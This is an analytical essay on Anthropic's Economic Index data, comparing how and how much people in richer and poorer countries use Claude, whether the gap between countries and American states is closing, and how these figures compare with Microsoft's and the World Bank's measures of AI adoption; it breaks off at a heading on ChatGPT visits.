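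## Do people in richer and poorer countries use Claude differently?

Two countries can have the same AUI but use Claude for different things. In January, Anthropic used its five economic primitives to compare how people in different countries use Claude, as well as how much they use it.

### How Claude rates conversations

To produce the primitives, Anthropic had Claude read each sampled conversation and answer nine set questions about it. Appel and colleagues reported these averages for Claude.ai in November 2025:

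| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
| | Time the person needs with AI | 15 minutes |
| | Whether the conversation covers several tasks | 9% do |
| Skills | Whether the user could have done the task alone | 88% could |
| | Years of schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 |
| | Years of schooling needed to understand the reply | 12.2 |
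| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19%, 35% |
| AI autonomy | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

All of these are Claude's estimates. Nobody timed the users or asked them whether they got what they wanted. Anthropic checked Claude's answers against a researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback, and dropped the questions that Claude answered badly. The company claims only that the ratings are directionally accurate. If Claude rates one group of tasks as longer than another, those tasks probably take longer, but the average of 3.1 hours could be well off.

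Comparisons between countries also require Claude's errors to be similar from one country to the next. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) provide a check on one of the primitives. They applied Anthropic's question about purpose to ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one of them labelled 194 of the conversations by hand. The automatic labels matched the hand labels 88% of the time, ranging from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. With about 50 conversations per country, the gap between Nigeria and India is about five conversations. The most common mistake was labelling a personal conversation as work.

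The purpose labels look good enough for comparing countries, though gaps of a few percentage points may not mean much. The success rating deserves more caution because Claude is grading its own work and often can't tell whether code ran or a landlord answered a letter.

### What people use Claude for

Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude conversations in lower-income countries, while work and personal use make up larger shares in higher-income countries. Anthropic found the largest coursework share in Indonesia.

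The pattern for work is probably the least reliable. The highest work shares were in Brazil and the Balkans, which are far from the richest places in the data. Anthropic also found no positive link between the share of work conversations and the AUI across countries, although it found one across American states.

These are also differences of degree. In September, Anthropic noted that software engineering was by far the most common use of Claude in almost every country, rich or poor.

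People in rich countries very likely use Claude more per person even for coursework, though it makes up a smaller share of their conversations. In November, Americans had 7.7 times as many Claude conversations per working-age person as Indonesians. Even if every Indonesian conversation had been about coursework, Americans would have needed a coursework share of only 13% to match them per person, and the worldwide average was 19%.

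Claude's users may also differ from other chatbot users in the same country. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of these conversations in each of the four countries, compared with 35% on Claude worldwide. Coursework and work each made up about a fifth of the ChatGPT conversations.

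Brazil has one of the highest work shares on Claude, but only about a fifth of the Brazilian ChatGPT conversations were for work. Part of the gap comes from the ChatGPT sample. The participants came from Clickworker, a website where people do small paid jobs online, and they are less likely than the general population to have office jobs. Still, the Claude figures alone give a misleading idea of what Brazilians do with AI.

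### Why the purposes differ

Anthropic offers several explanations for the link between income and purpose, and favours an adoption curve. On this account, the first people in a country to use Claude are students and technical users with specific jobs to do. Casual users come later and ask for help with recipes, travel plans and relationship problems. Poorer countries are at an earlier stage of this curve, so their mix of purposes should come to resemble that of richer countries as use spreads.

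Alternatively, money could explain the difference. A student can get a lot of help from the free version of Claude, while a software engineer soon needs a subscription. Anthropic also suggests that people in richer countries have more free time and steadier internet connections, which make it easier to use Claude for nonessential tasks.

#### Evidence for an adoption curve

Changes over time are the best evidence for the adoption curve. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework had fallen from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. It attributed these changes partly to school holidays in some countries and partly to an influx of casual users.

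Holidays explain at most part of the change. If only coursework use had fallen, work would have risen to about 50% of conversations and personal use to about 38%. Instead, work slipped from 46% to 45%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and personal use rose well past 38%. New casual users would explain that, as would programmers moving their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, Anthropic's separate coding tool, which Anthropic says was also happening.

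Newer users do seem to be more casual. In February, 44% of conversations among the newest users were personal, compared with 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found something similar in Brazil, where work accounted for almost half of ChatGPT conversations in early 2023 but later settled at around a fifth.

All of this makes the adoption curve a plausible account of how a product spreads, but it doesn't show that people in Indonesia and Denmark use Claude differently *because* the two countries are at different points on the curve.

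#### Evidence on price

The pattern persists when the chatbot is free, which suggests that price doesn't explain it. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied about 687,000 conversations that regular users had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories and worked out what each person mainly used it for.

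They then calculated how closely each purpose followed GDP per capita, on a scale from -1 (a perfect inverse ranking) to 1 (a perfect match):

| Main purpose | Correlation with GDP per capita |
|---|---|
| Schooling | -0.64 |
| Paid work and job search | -0.38 |
| Leisure | 0.69 |

So people in poorer countries leaned towards schoolwork and people in richer countries towards leisure, even though nobody was paying. The result for work is the reverse of the one for Claude. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that people in rich countries who use AI for their jobs may have moved to paid chatbots. If so, their move would lower the work share on Copilot and raise it on products like Claude. Ability to pay could then explain which chatbot people use for work, but it would be a weaker explanation for the extra coursework in poorer countries.

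Their data also suggest that a country where many users are students will show a lot of coursework, whatever its other users do. Of the people who ever used Copilot for schooling, 58% used it mostly for schooling. Only 31% of those who ever used it for leisure used it mostly for leisure.

Age is another possible explanation, though Anthropic doesn't list it. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, and in the ChatGPT data the youngest users leaned most towards coursework. If so, some of the pattern might remain even if AI use became as widespread in Indonesia as in Denmark.

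#### Free time and internet access

Free time and good internet connections are less convincing explanations for the difference. Personal use made up most of the ChatGPT conversations from Nigeria and Pakistan, and much of it was practical. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found people asking about symptoms and medicines, and translation between Urdu and English was the most common topic in Pakistan. But the people in this sample do paid work online, so they must have reasonably good internet access, and their conversations can't show how a poor connection changes what people ask.

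#### Is coursework a worse use?

Anthropic treats coursework as an early stage that countries move on from. It has a partnership with Rwanda's government and ALX, a technology training provider, in which participants first learn the basics of AI and some graduates then get a year of Claude Pro. Anthropic says this should help people move from educational use to a wider range of applications. (A free subscription would help whether the obstacle was experience or money, so the programme won't reveal much about which explanation is right.)

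Coursework may be a fairly good use of AI in poorer countries. Earlier research on the internet found that disadvantaged people used it more for entertainment and less for learning than better-off people did. Daepp and Slaughter found the reverse for AI, and they think it could help poorer countries catch up if students are learning. It probably won't if students are mostly getting Claude or Copilot to write their essays. Neither company's conversation data include exam results or later earnings, so they can't show which is happening.

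### Handing over tasks or working together

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how the user works with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task, even if they make a few corrections along the way. It counts as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude, asks for an explanation, or asks Claude to check their own work. In November, Anthropic classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation.

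Autonomy is a separate measure from automation. Asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French is automation, because Claude does the whole job, but it involves little autonomy, because the paragraph largely determines the translation. Designing a website from a one-line description would involve much more autonomy.

In countries with higher use per person, which are mostly richer, people tend to:

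- work with Claude more and hand over whole tasks less
- leave fewer decisions to Claude
- bring tasks that would take a person less time to do alone

None of these relationships was statistically significant among American states, which are fewer than the countries and differ much less in income.

The difference in task length suggests that people in poorer countries don't use Claude only for simple things. In March, Anthropic called it a paradox that use in lower-income countries is sometimes more complex, and attributed this to technical users adopting Claude first.

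That explanation seems to conflict with the finding on automation. Anthropic also reported in March that people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it, and less likely to simply give it orders. If experienced technical users dominate in poorer countries, there should be more collaboration there, but there is less. The two findings can both hold if the first users in a poor country are early by local standards but signed up recently.

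The kind of task doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Anthropic noted in June that it had previously found that people in lower-income countries delegate more to Claude, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks.

Having Claude do a whole task may be more productive than collaborating with it. A shopkeeper who has Claude write a whole supplier contract, for example, might save more time than a lawyer who spends an hour discussing one clause with it. The extra automation in poorer countries could mean that people there get more done, or that they accept worse results because they lack the time or knowledge to improve them.

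### What users say AI can do

Conversations don't show how much of a person's job AI could take on. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying Claude users about this and other questions, and published the first results in June. It asked people what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, in five bands from almost none to nearly all. It then linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their Claude sessions.

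The average share was about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries. People in richer and poorer countries expected roughly the same increase over the next year. Respondents in lower-income countries were also more worried about people losing their jobs.

Anthropic thinks AI may be able to replace a larger share of workers' daily tasks in lower-income countries than in richer ones. This would be surprising, because standard estimates based on occupations suggest that richer economies are more exposed to AI. But those estimates cover whole workforces, including farmers and drivers, while the survey covers people who already use Claude regularly.

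The respondents are unusual in other ways too. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers. Another 23% were managers. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but it couldn't control who replied, and it left out anyone with fewer than five sessions during the period it studied. Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population.

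This selection could distort the comparison between countries, because Claude users in a poor country may differ more from the rest of the population than Claude users in a rich one do. If a programmer in Lagos and a programmer in Zurich both answered, the Lagos programmer's job would be much less typical of work in Nigeria than the Zurich programmer's would be of work in Switzerland.

Work experience might explain part of the gap. People with at least 15 years of experience gave a figure roughly 10 points lower than people in their first year of work, a difference as large as the gap between countries. If respondents in poorer countries are younger and so less experienced, that accounts for some of the gap. Experience could explain all of it only if nearly all respondents in poorer countries were beginners and nearly all in richer countries were veterans, which is unlikely.

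Habits may also matter. People who hand over more of their tasks to Claude also say that AI can do more of their work, and people in poorer countries hand over more. They may have learned what Claude can do by giving it more tasks, or they may hand over more because they already thought highly of it.

Even if the 10-point gap is real, it doesn't clearly support or undermine the warning about inequality. If AI can do more of the work in poorer countries, each user there might gain more from it, but employers there might also need fewer people.

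### Do better-educated countries gain more from the same use?

Anthropic based its inference that better-educated countries may benefit more from AI mainly on a close correlation between the average schooling needed to understand users' prompts and the average needed to understand Claude's replies. The correlation was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across American states.

Anthropic concluded that the way people prompt an AI "determines how effective it can be". This goes well beyond the evidence, because the schooling needed to read a reply doesn't measure how useful the reply is. A farmer might ask in plain words why the lower leaves of her maize are turning yellow, and Claude might answer just as plainly that the soil may be short of nitrogen. The question and the answer would both score low, but the answer could save much of her harvest. A doctoral student who has Claude polish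 an abstract might gain very little, even though the prompt and the reply would both score high.

The correlation also has simpler explanations. A question about tax law contains legal terms, and so does any good answer. Claude also tends to match the user's style, which is often what the user wants. Since Claude rated both the prompts and the replies, any quirk in its judgement would tend to affect both ratings.

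Some of the difference between countries may come from language. Daepp and Slaughter found that in Asia and Africa, the share of Copilot users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the share of the population who know English. An engineer writing in her second or third language may use short, simple sentences, and Claude could easily underestimate her schooling as a result.

In Anthropic's June report, the reading levels of prompts and replies were still closely related, with a correlation of 0.87, but replies averaged about one year of schooling above the prompts. The gap was widest, at 2.6 years, when people asked for images and graphics, and close to zero for blog posts and academic papers. Anthropic noted that some of the gap may be stylistic, since people type casually and Claude answers in polished prose. The same caution applies to the January finding.

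#### Success rates

Anthropic found that Claude completed tasks less often in countries where prompts required more schooling, the opposite of what one might expect if sophisticated prompts made Claude more effective. Among American states the relationship was positive, but it was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for income, purpose and other features of the conversations.

Anthropic suggests, plausibly, that people in better-educated countries attempt harder tasks. Figures for different kinds of request support this. Claude succeeded at 78% of requests for help with everyday life, which needed about 9 years of schooling to understand, but at only 61% of software development requests, which needed nearly 14. So the lower success rate doesn't show that users in these countries get less out of Claude, though success rates don't support the claim that they get more, either.

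#### Time saved

Anthropic has better evidence on speed. It estimates that Claude makes tasks 9 times faster when the prompt requires 12 years of schooling, and 12 times faster when it requires 16. If those estimates are right, people who use Claude for more advanced tasks get a bigger speed-up.

But the difference in time saved is small. A task that takes an hour without AI would take just under 7 minutes at the lower speed-up and 5 minutes at the higher one, saving 53 or 55 minutes. Claude also succeeds slightly less often at college-level tasks (66%) than at tasks that need less than a high school education (70%). If failed attempts save no time, the average saving is about 36 or 37 minutes per hour of work in both cases.

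Anthropic says that complex tasks keep their advantage after an adjustment for success rates. The adjusted speed-up is lower but still larger for harder tasks, at about 8 times compared with about 6 times for simpler ones, while the advantage in minutes saved does not survive. Time saved on harder tasks is worth more money because graduates usually earn more per hour, but it is about the same percentage of the time spent on those tasks. Whether the ratio between two countries' incomes grows depends on percentage gains.

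Anthropic could still be right that education helps. A well-educated user may be better at spotting a wrong answer or knowing what to ask next, and the reading level of a prompt doesn't measure either skill. Practice may help too, since experienced users have more successful conversations, but practice with Claude isn't the same as schooling. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to give people with different levels of education the same tasks, with and without AI, and compare how much AI improved each group's results.

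## Is the gap in use between countries closing?

The gap in Claude use between countries did not close from August 2025 to February 2026. It barely changed in the first three months, then widened slightly. Over the same period, the gap between American states narrowed, quickly at first and then more slowly. These trends are short and based on only three one-week samples from Anthropic.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

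Anthropic tracks the gap with two standard tools for studying inequality. Suppose the world had only five countries, with AUIs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.6. To draw a Lorenz curve, line them up from lowest to highest and keep a running total:

| Countries counted | Running total of AUIs | Share of the total | Share if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest one | 0.2 | 4% | 20% |
| Lowest two | 0.6 | 12% | 40% |
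| Lowest three | 1.2 | 24% | 60% |
| Lowest four | 2.4 | 48% | 80% |
| All five | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

The Lorenz curve plots the third column against the fourth. If every country had the same score, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the scores are, the further the curve falls below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal. In this example it is 0.45.

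In the Gini across countries, each country counts once, whatever its population, so Luxembourg has as much weight as India. If India's score doubled, more than a sixth of the world's people would live in a country that used Claude twice as much as before, but the Gini would hardly change. The Gini can therefore move differently from inequality between people.

### August to November 2025

In January, Anthropic plotted the countries' Lorenz curves for August and November together, and the two were nearly the same. It concluded from this that low-use countries were neither catching up nor falling further behind. Individual countries' scores did change a good deal. Israel's and India's fell, for example, while Indonesia's rose by a third, but such changes roughly cancelled out across all countries.

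Among American states, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.32. Anthropic calculated that if it kept falling by 0.05 every three months, use per person would be equal in every state in about two years. This projection is crude because gaps tend to shrink more slowly as they get smaller. To account for this, Anthropic also fitted a model in which the decline slows.

### The convergence model

The model assumes that every state is heading for a score of 1 and closes the same fraction of its remaining gap each quarter. Anthropic measures the gap on a logarithmic scale, so a state at 2 is as far from 1 as a state at 0.5:

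**ln(AUI this quarter) = β × ln(AUI last quarter)**

If β is 1, nothing changes. If β is 0.77, a state that starts at 2 falls to 1.71 after one quarter, 1.51 after two quarters and 1.28 after a year. A state that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78 at the same points.

After *n* quarters, a fraction βⁿ of the original gap remains. The time needed to close half of it is therefore ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β) quarters, and the time needed to close 90% is ln(0.1) ÷ ln(β). Here is what Anthropic's main values of β imply:

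| β | Origin | Time to close half the gap | Time to close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Simple regression | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 0.86 | Corrected for noise, weighted by population | 1.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.89 | Corrected for noise, unweighted | 1.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.99 | Benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 17 years | 57 years |

Anthropic's headline estimate, that states would reach equal use in 2–5 years, covers the first three rows of the table. In the model, states never reach exactly equal use, and "equal" here means that 90% of the gap has closed. A state that started with a score of 2 would then have a score of 1.07.

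For the benchmark in the last row, Anthropic cites work by Kalanyi and colleagues, who found that hiring related to new technologies took around 50 years to spread fully across the United States. Anthropic concluded that Claude was spreading roughly ten times as fast. The comparison is loose because hiring can't spread to a new place until employers create jobs there, while anyone with a browser can open a Claude account in a few minutes.

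The assumption that all states are heading for the same level is also doubtful, because a state's use closely follows its share of computer workers. States with many programmers may keep using Claude more than farming states, in which case the gap would shrink for a while and then stop. The assumption would be even harder to defend for countries, whose incomes and jobs differ far more. Anthropic applied the model only to states.

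### Noise that looks like convergence

Chance can make β come out below 1 even if nobody's use has changed. Suppose the August sample happens to include unusually many conversations from Oregon. Oregon's score is then too high, and it will probably fall in November because the next sample is unlikely to overcount Oregon in the same way. States that were undercounted in August will probably rise. Both changes would look like convergence in a regression.

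Israel, Singapore, Australia and South Korea were four of the top five countries in August, and all four had lower scores in November. Some of that fall may be real, but countries that lead a list in any one week are there partly because chance raised their scores that week, so their scores tend to fall afterwards.

To produce a β of 0.77 with no real convergence, noise would have to make up 23% of the variation in the August scores. Counting error is far too small for that, because the average state had about 4,000 conversations in the sample, which gives a margin of about 3%. Other temporary influences, such as university holidays or a burst of automated traffic, could be larger.

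Anthropic tried to correct for noise with two-stage least squares. It first predicted each state's August score from how closely the state's mix of jobs matches the tasks people bring to Claude, and then compared the November scores with those predictions instead of the actual August scores. Job statistics come from a separate source, so noise in the August sample doesn't affect them. The correction raised β to 0.89, or to 0.86 with states weighted by working-age population.

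The corrected estimates are less precise. Only the 0.89 estimate is statistically distinguishable from 1, and only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't rule out much slower convergence.

The correction is also open to doubt, because it works only if a state's mix of jobs affects its November score solely through its August score. Programmers were moving their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which would have cut Claude.ai conversations most in states with many programmers. This drop would look like convergence in the regression, even if those programmers were using Claude more than before.

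The fall in the Gini is a useful check because noise of the same size in both samples would change the order of the states without narrowing the overall spread. The Gini fell by about 14% in one quarter, and the corrected values of β imply that gaps shrink by 11% to 14% a quarter. So the states' use of Claude.ai probably did converge, at roughly the corrected pace rather than the faster uncorrected one.

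### Growth by income band

In *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, Strauss questioned the finding that the gap between countries was stable. He pointed out that a Gini can look steady over a few months even when countries are growing at different rates, and that such differences compound. He therefore calculated the median change between August and November for each of the three income bands he had used in his regressions, leaving out the Seychelles:

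| Income band | Median change in use |
|---|---|
| High | +26% |
| Low | +22% |
| Middle | +14% |

If these rates continued, the typical high-income country would gain about 10% a quarter on the typical middle-income one, and the ratio between them would double in under two years. It would gain only about 3% a quarter on the typical low-income country, and that ratio would take more than five years to double. Use grew faster in the poorest band than in the middle one, so the pattern is more complicated than rich countries pulling away from poor ones.

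Strauss called the result "by no means conclusive", and chance is one reason for caution. A country with 200 conversations in each sample could easily show a 20% change in either direction even if its use hadn't changed. Taking the median of nearly forty countries removes much but not all of this noise, and he gives no margins of error. The difference between 26% and 22% could well be due to chance.

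The rise in all three bands is also odd, because the population-weighted average of the scores is always 1. The medians can all rise because each country counts once, so many small countries can go up while a few large ones go down. India's share of conversations fell by 1.4 percentage points, which would be enough to raise use by 14% in countries that together had 10% of conversations. A change in how Anthropic counted conversations or population could also have lifted most scores at once.

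Whatever the reason, the 26% is growth relative to the average, not growth in the number of conversations.

### February 2026

Strauss's worry about compounding looked more plausible after the next sample. In March, Anthropic reported that use had become slightly more concentrated across countries. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Anthropic's summary describes this as a change since the previous report, while the main text seems to measure it from August. The starting date makes little difference, because concentration hardly changed between August and November.

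#### What the 48% means

Anthropic calculates the 48% by adding up the per-person rates of all countries and taking the top 20's share of that sum, which may differ from their share of all Claude conversations. Singapore's score of 5.53 therefore counts about twenty times as much as India's 0.28, although India produces far more conversations.

A share of total conversations can differ a lot from a share of summed per-person rates. In November, the five American states with the most conversations accounted for half of the national total. In August, the five states with the highest use per person accounted for only 30% of the sum of all states' per-person rates.

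If the comparison covers the 116 countries that Anthropic ranks, equal use of Claude would give any 20 of them about 17% of the sum. In that case, the rise in the top 20's share from 45% to 48% means that their average rate went from about 3.9 to about 4.4 times the average in the other countries, so the gap widened modestly.

Anthropic also wrote that the country Gini had risen, but didn't give the values in its main text. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5*, a secondary summary, gives a rise from 0.46 to 0.50. These figures need some caution, because the same summary gives 0.31 for American states in November, where Anthropic's January report had 0.32. They are still plausible, because if countries' scores follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a rise of that size would add about three percentage points to the share of the top 20, as Anthropic reported.

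#### Did the timing of the sample matter?

The week of 5–12 February overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, according to a footnote in the March report by Massenkoff, Lyubich and colleagues. The Super Bowl audience is mostly American, so the advertisements may have raised the American score. A higher American score can't explain much of the change in concentration, because the United States counts as only one country. It probably has about 3% of the summed rates, so even a 20% jump in American use would have added about half a percentage point to the top 20's share.

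School holidays may better explain the widening. Massenkoff and colleagues found that coursework's share of conversations fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break, and by 5 points where school was in session. Coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, so their total use falls proportionally more when coursework declines. If coursework halved everywhere, a country where it made up 30% of conversations would lose 15% of its total, while a country where it made up 10% would lose 5%. Some of the widening could therefore disappear when students return to class.

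#### Ratios between individual countries

The November and February scores are hard to compare. India's score rose by 27%, from 0.22 to 0.28, but its share of conversations rose by only 7%, from 5.8% to 6.2%. India's share of the working-age population can't have changed enough in three months to explain the difference, so Anthropic must have calculated some of these figures differently.

Conversations that Anthropic couldn't assign to a country are a likely explanation. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) counted 805,387 conversations with a country code in the February sample of a million. Including the rest in the total lowers every country's share by about a fifth.

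Dividing one country's score by another's avoids this problem, because a change in the total affects both scores equally. The table shows each country's conversations per working-age person, divided by India's. The American figure for February is an estimate based on the American and Indian shares of conversations.

| Country | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 26 | 22 | 19 |
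| Singapore | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Australia | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| United States | 13 | 17 | 16 |

Israel's lead over India shrank by about a quarter, while Singapore's and the United States' leads grew and Australia's stayed the same. Choosing the right pair of countries could support almost any conclusion about whether the gap is closing, which is a good reason to prefer measures that cover every country, despite their faults.

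#### Slower convergence among the states

American states continued to converge, but more slowly. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24% of the sum of all states' per-person rates in February, down from 30% in August. The top ten's share fell from 40% in November to 38% in February. According to Business Data Solutions, the Gini coefficient fell by 0.06 in the first quarter and 0.02 in the second.

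Washington, D.C., and Utah may account for much of the drop from 30% to 24%. In August, Anthropic gave each a score of 3.8, followed by California at 2.1 and New York and Virginia at 1.6 each. The top two made up well over half of the top five's total, so a large fall in their scores alone could explain the whole drop.

Anthropic raised its estimate of how long the states would take to reach roughly equal use from 2–5 years to 5–9. The 5-year figure comes from the version of the model that weights states by population, and the 9-year figure from the version that doesn't. Under the same 90% definition, these figures correspond to a β of about 0.89 and 0.94.

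This slowdown could mean that noise exaggerated the first estimate, or that states are settling at different levels of use because their mixes of jobs differ. Three samples are too few to tell these explanations apart. Even the slower estimated pace is several times faster than the 20th-century benchmark, but the estimate changed a lot in one quarter.

### Is use spreading within countries?

A country's AUI can stay the same while its use of Claude spreads to more kinds of work. Fan and Nguyen looked for such a spread in the same three samples. They matched each conversation to the occupation that normally does the task, then measured whether use leaned towards better-paid occupations. Their index is 0 if use doesn't lean either way and close to 1 if nearly all of it is matched to the best-paid occupations.

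The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up less than 5% of Tanzania's workers, so only a very small group could use Claude for their usual work. A small rise in Tanzania's AUI could come entirely from that group, with no change in use among farmers and shop workers.

Fan and Nguyen conclude that use is broadening in a growing number of countries. Their index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November, and in 53 of 110 between November and February. But 53 of 110 is slightly less than half, about as many as we would expect if the index were drifting up and down at random, so the count is weak evidence of a general trend.

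They also found that the index was more likely to fall where English is an official language. They think this is because AI models learn more about how institutions work in English-speaking countries, which makes their answers useful in more occupations. If so, it may be harder for AI use to spread beyond the first group of professional users in many poorer countries.

Fan and Nguyen warn that any broadening could reflect changes in Claude's customer base. Claude has historically attracted more software engineers than its competitors, so its use would spread to other occupations as it won ordinary users from other chatbots, even if nobody new took up AI. The same caution applies to all the trends in this section.

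### June 2026 and after

Anthropic gave no new estimate of convergence between countries or between states in the main text of its June report. It had also begun sampling continuously and combining ordinary chats with Cowork, a newer product that people use for longer tasks. Continuous sampling should eventually make trends easier to see, because a single week of holidays or advertising will matter less. For now, it makes the new figures hard to compare with the old ones.

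Tarre reported that Australia rose to first place in the June edition, with a score about 50% higher than the 4.1 Anthropic gave it in February. Australians' use relative to the average could have grown that much in a few months, but the new sampling method and the addition of Cowork may explain some of the increase.

Israel already scored 7.0 in August 2025, so Australia's new score of more than 6 does not show that the leaders have moved further ahead. The scores of countries like Nigeria and Tanzania would better show whether the gap is closing. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's country dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update.

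## Do other measures of AI use show the same gap?

Other measures also show more AI use in richer countries, but they disagree about how much more. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that AI users are not quite twice as common in the Global North (wealthy industrialised countries) as in the Global South. The World Bank's *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) estimates that ChatGPT visits per internet user are nearly 50 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. The two studies compare different groups of countries, and Microsoft counts people rather than visits. Both also rely on estimates for much of what they can't observe.

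### How Microsoft estimates the number of AI users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method behind Microsoft's figures. Many Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data, called telemetry, which shows when someone visits an AI service. The researchers track 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They then scale up from Windows users to everyone aged 15 to 64:

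**AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × adjustment for computer ownership × adjustment for phones**

For the first term, the researchers ignore anyone who used the computer for less than 90 minutes in a month. People can refuse to send telemetry, and in parts of Europe most do. Where fewer people than average share their data, they blend the country's figure with the world average. Suppose 60% of the observed users in a country use AI, the world average is 40%, and people there are half as likely as average to share data. The two figures get equal weight, and the estimate is 50%.

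The second term adjusts for people who have no computer or tablet. It is an index that runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices per person to 1 in the countries with the most, so it doesn't give the actual share of people who own a device.

Windows telemetry doesn't cover phones, so the third term relies on the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. If 10% of people use AI on a computer and mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, Misra and colleagues assume that 15% use AI on a phone. They also assume that the two habits are independent, so 1.5% of people do both and the total is 23.5%. They acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger, which would make the total slightly too high.

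These adjustments matter most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone. The estimates there depend on the minority who have computers, and those people probably have more use for AI than people without them. The minimum of 0.1 also raises the estimates for the poorest countries. The researchers assumed this minimum rather than measuring it, because the results would otherwise have been unrealistically low.

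Countries with little traffic or fewer than 2 million people get a regional average. Nigeria therefore has the same score as Ghana, Mali and Niger (8.71%), and Tanzania the same as Ethiopia and Somalia (6.37%). The data can't show differences within these groups. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates, also warns of weak coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

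### Is Microsoft's gap widening?

In January 2026, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) put AI use at 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft has since published two updates. The second came out on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported its main figures.

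| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and wrote in January that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but the ratio between the two adoption rates has barely changed. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

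As with incomes, the absolute gap grows even when AI use rises by the same percentage everywhere, so the ratio is the better measure. In Microsoft's data, that ratio has been roughly stable.

Dividing countries into North and South also separates rich from poor only crudely. The averages imply that only about a fifth of working-age people live in Microsoft's Global North. The South must therefore include China and nearly all other middle-income countries, which together have far more people than the poorest countries.

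### Microsoft and Claude compared

The two sources can be compared country by country for mid-2025. The last two columns divide each country's figure by India's:

| Country | People using AI | AI users, relative to India | Claude conversations per person, relative to India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 4.1 | 17 |
| Australia | 34.5% | 2.4 | 15 |
| Israel | 33.9% | 2.4 | 26 |
| United States | 26.3% | 1.8 | 13 |
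| India | 14.2% | 1 | 1 |

If both sources were right, the average American AI user would have had about seven times as many Claude conversations as the average Indian AI user (13 ÷ 1.8). Americans may use AI more heavily or be more likely to choose Claude over another chatbot. Microsoft may also have overestimated the number of users in India. All three probably contribute, but neither dataset shows how much each one does.

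The rankings also differ. The United States is near the top for Claude use but was 21st in Microsoft's latest ranking, with 33.0% of people using AI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 73.3% of people using AI according to RYT9. 凤凰网 gives 70.1%, which was the previous quarter's figure.

Qatar also made Microsoft's top ten, so the low use of Claude in the Gulf is partly due to a preference for other chatbots. A shortage of office jobs, which could explain low AI use in an oil economy, doesn't seem to reduce AI use in these two countries. It may still matter in Kuwait, where Misra and colleagues estimated that 18% of people used AI, compared with 40% in Spain, which has a similar income per person.

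The order of Brazil and Mexico also depends on the measure. Brazilians had about 1.6 times as many Claude conversations per person as Mexicans in November 2025, but Microsoft estimates that in mid-2025 a slightly larger share of people used AI in Mexico (16.7%) than in Brazil (15.6%). Brazil's lead on Claude therefore probably reflects Claude's popularity there, or a group of heavy users, more than how many Brazilians use AI.

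### Visits to ChatGPT

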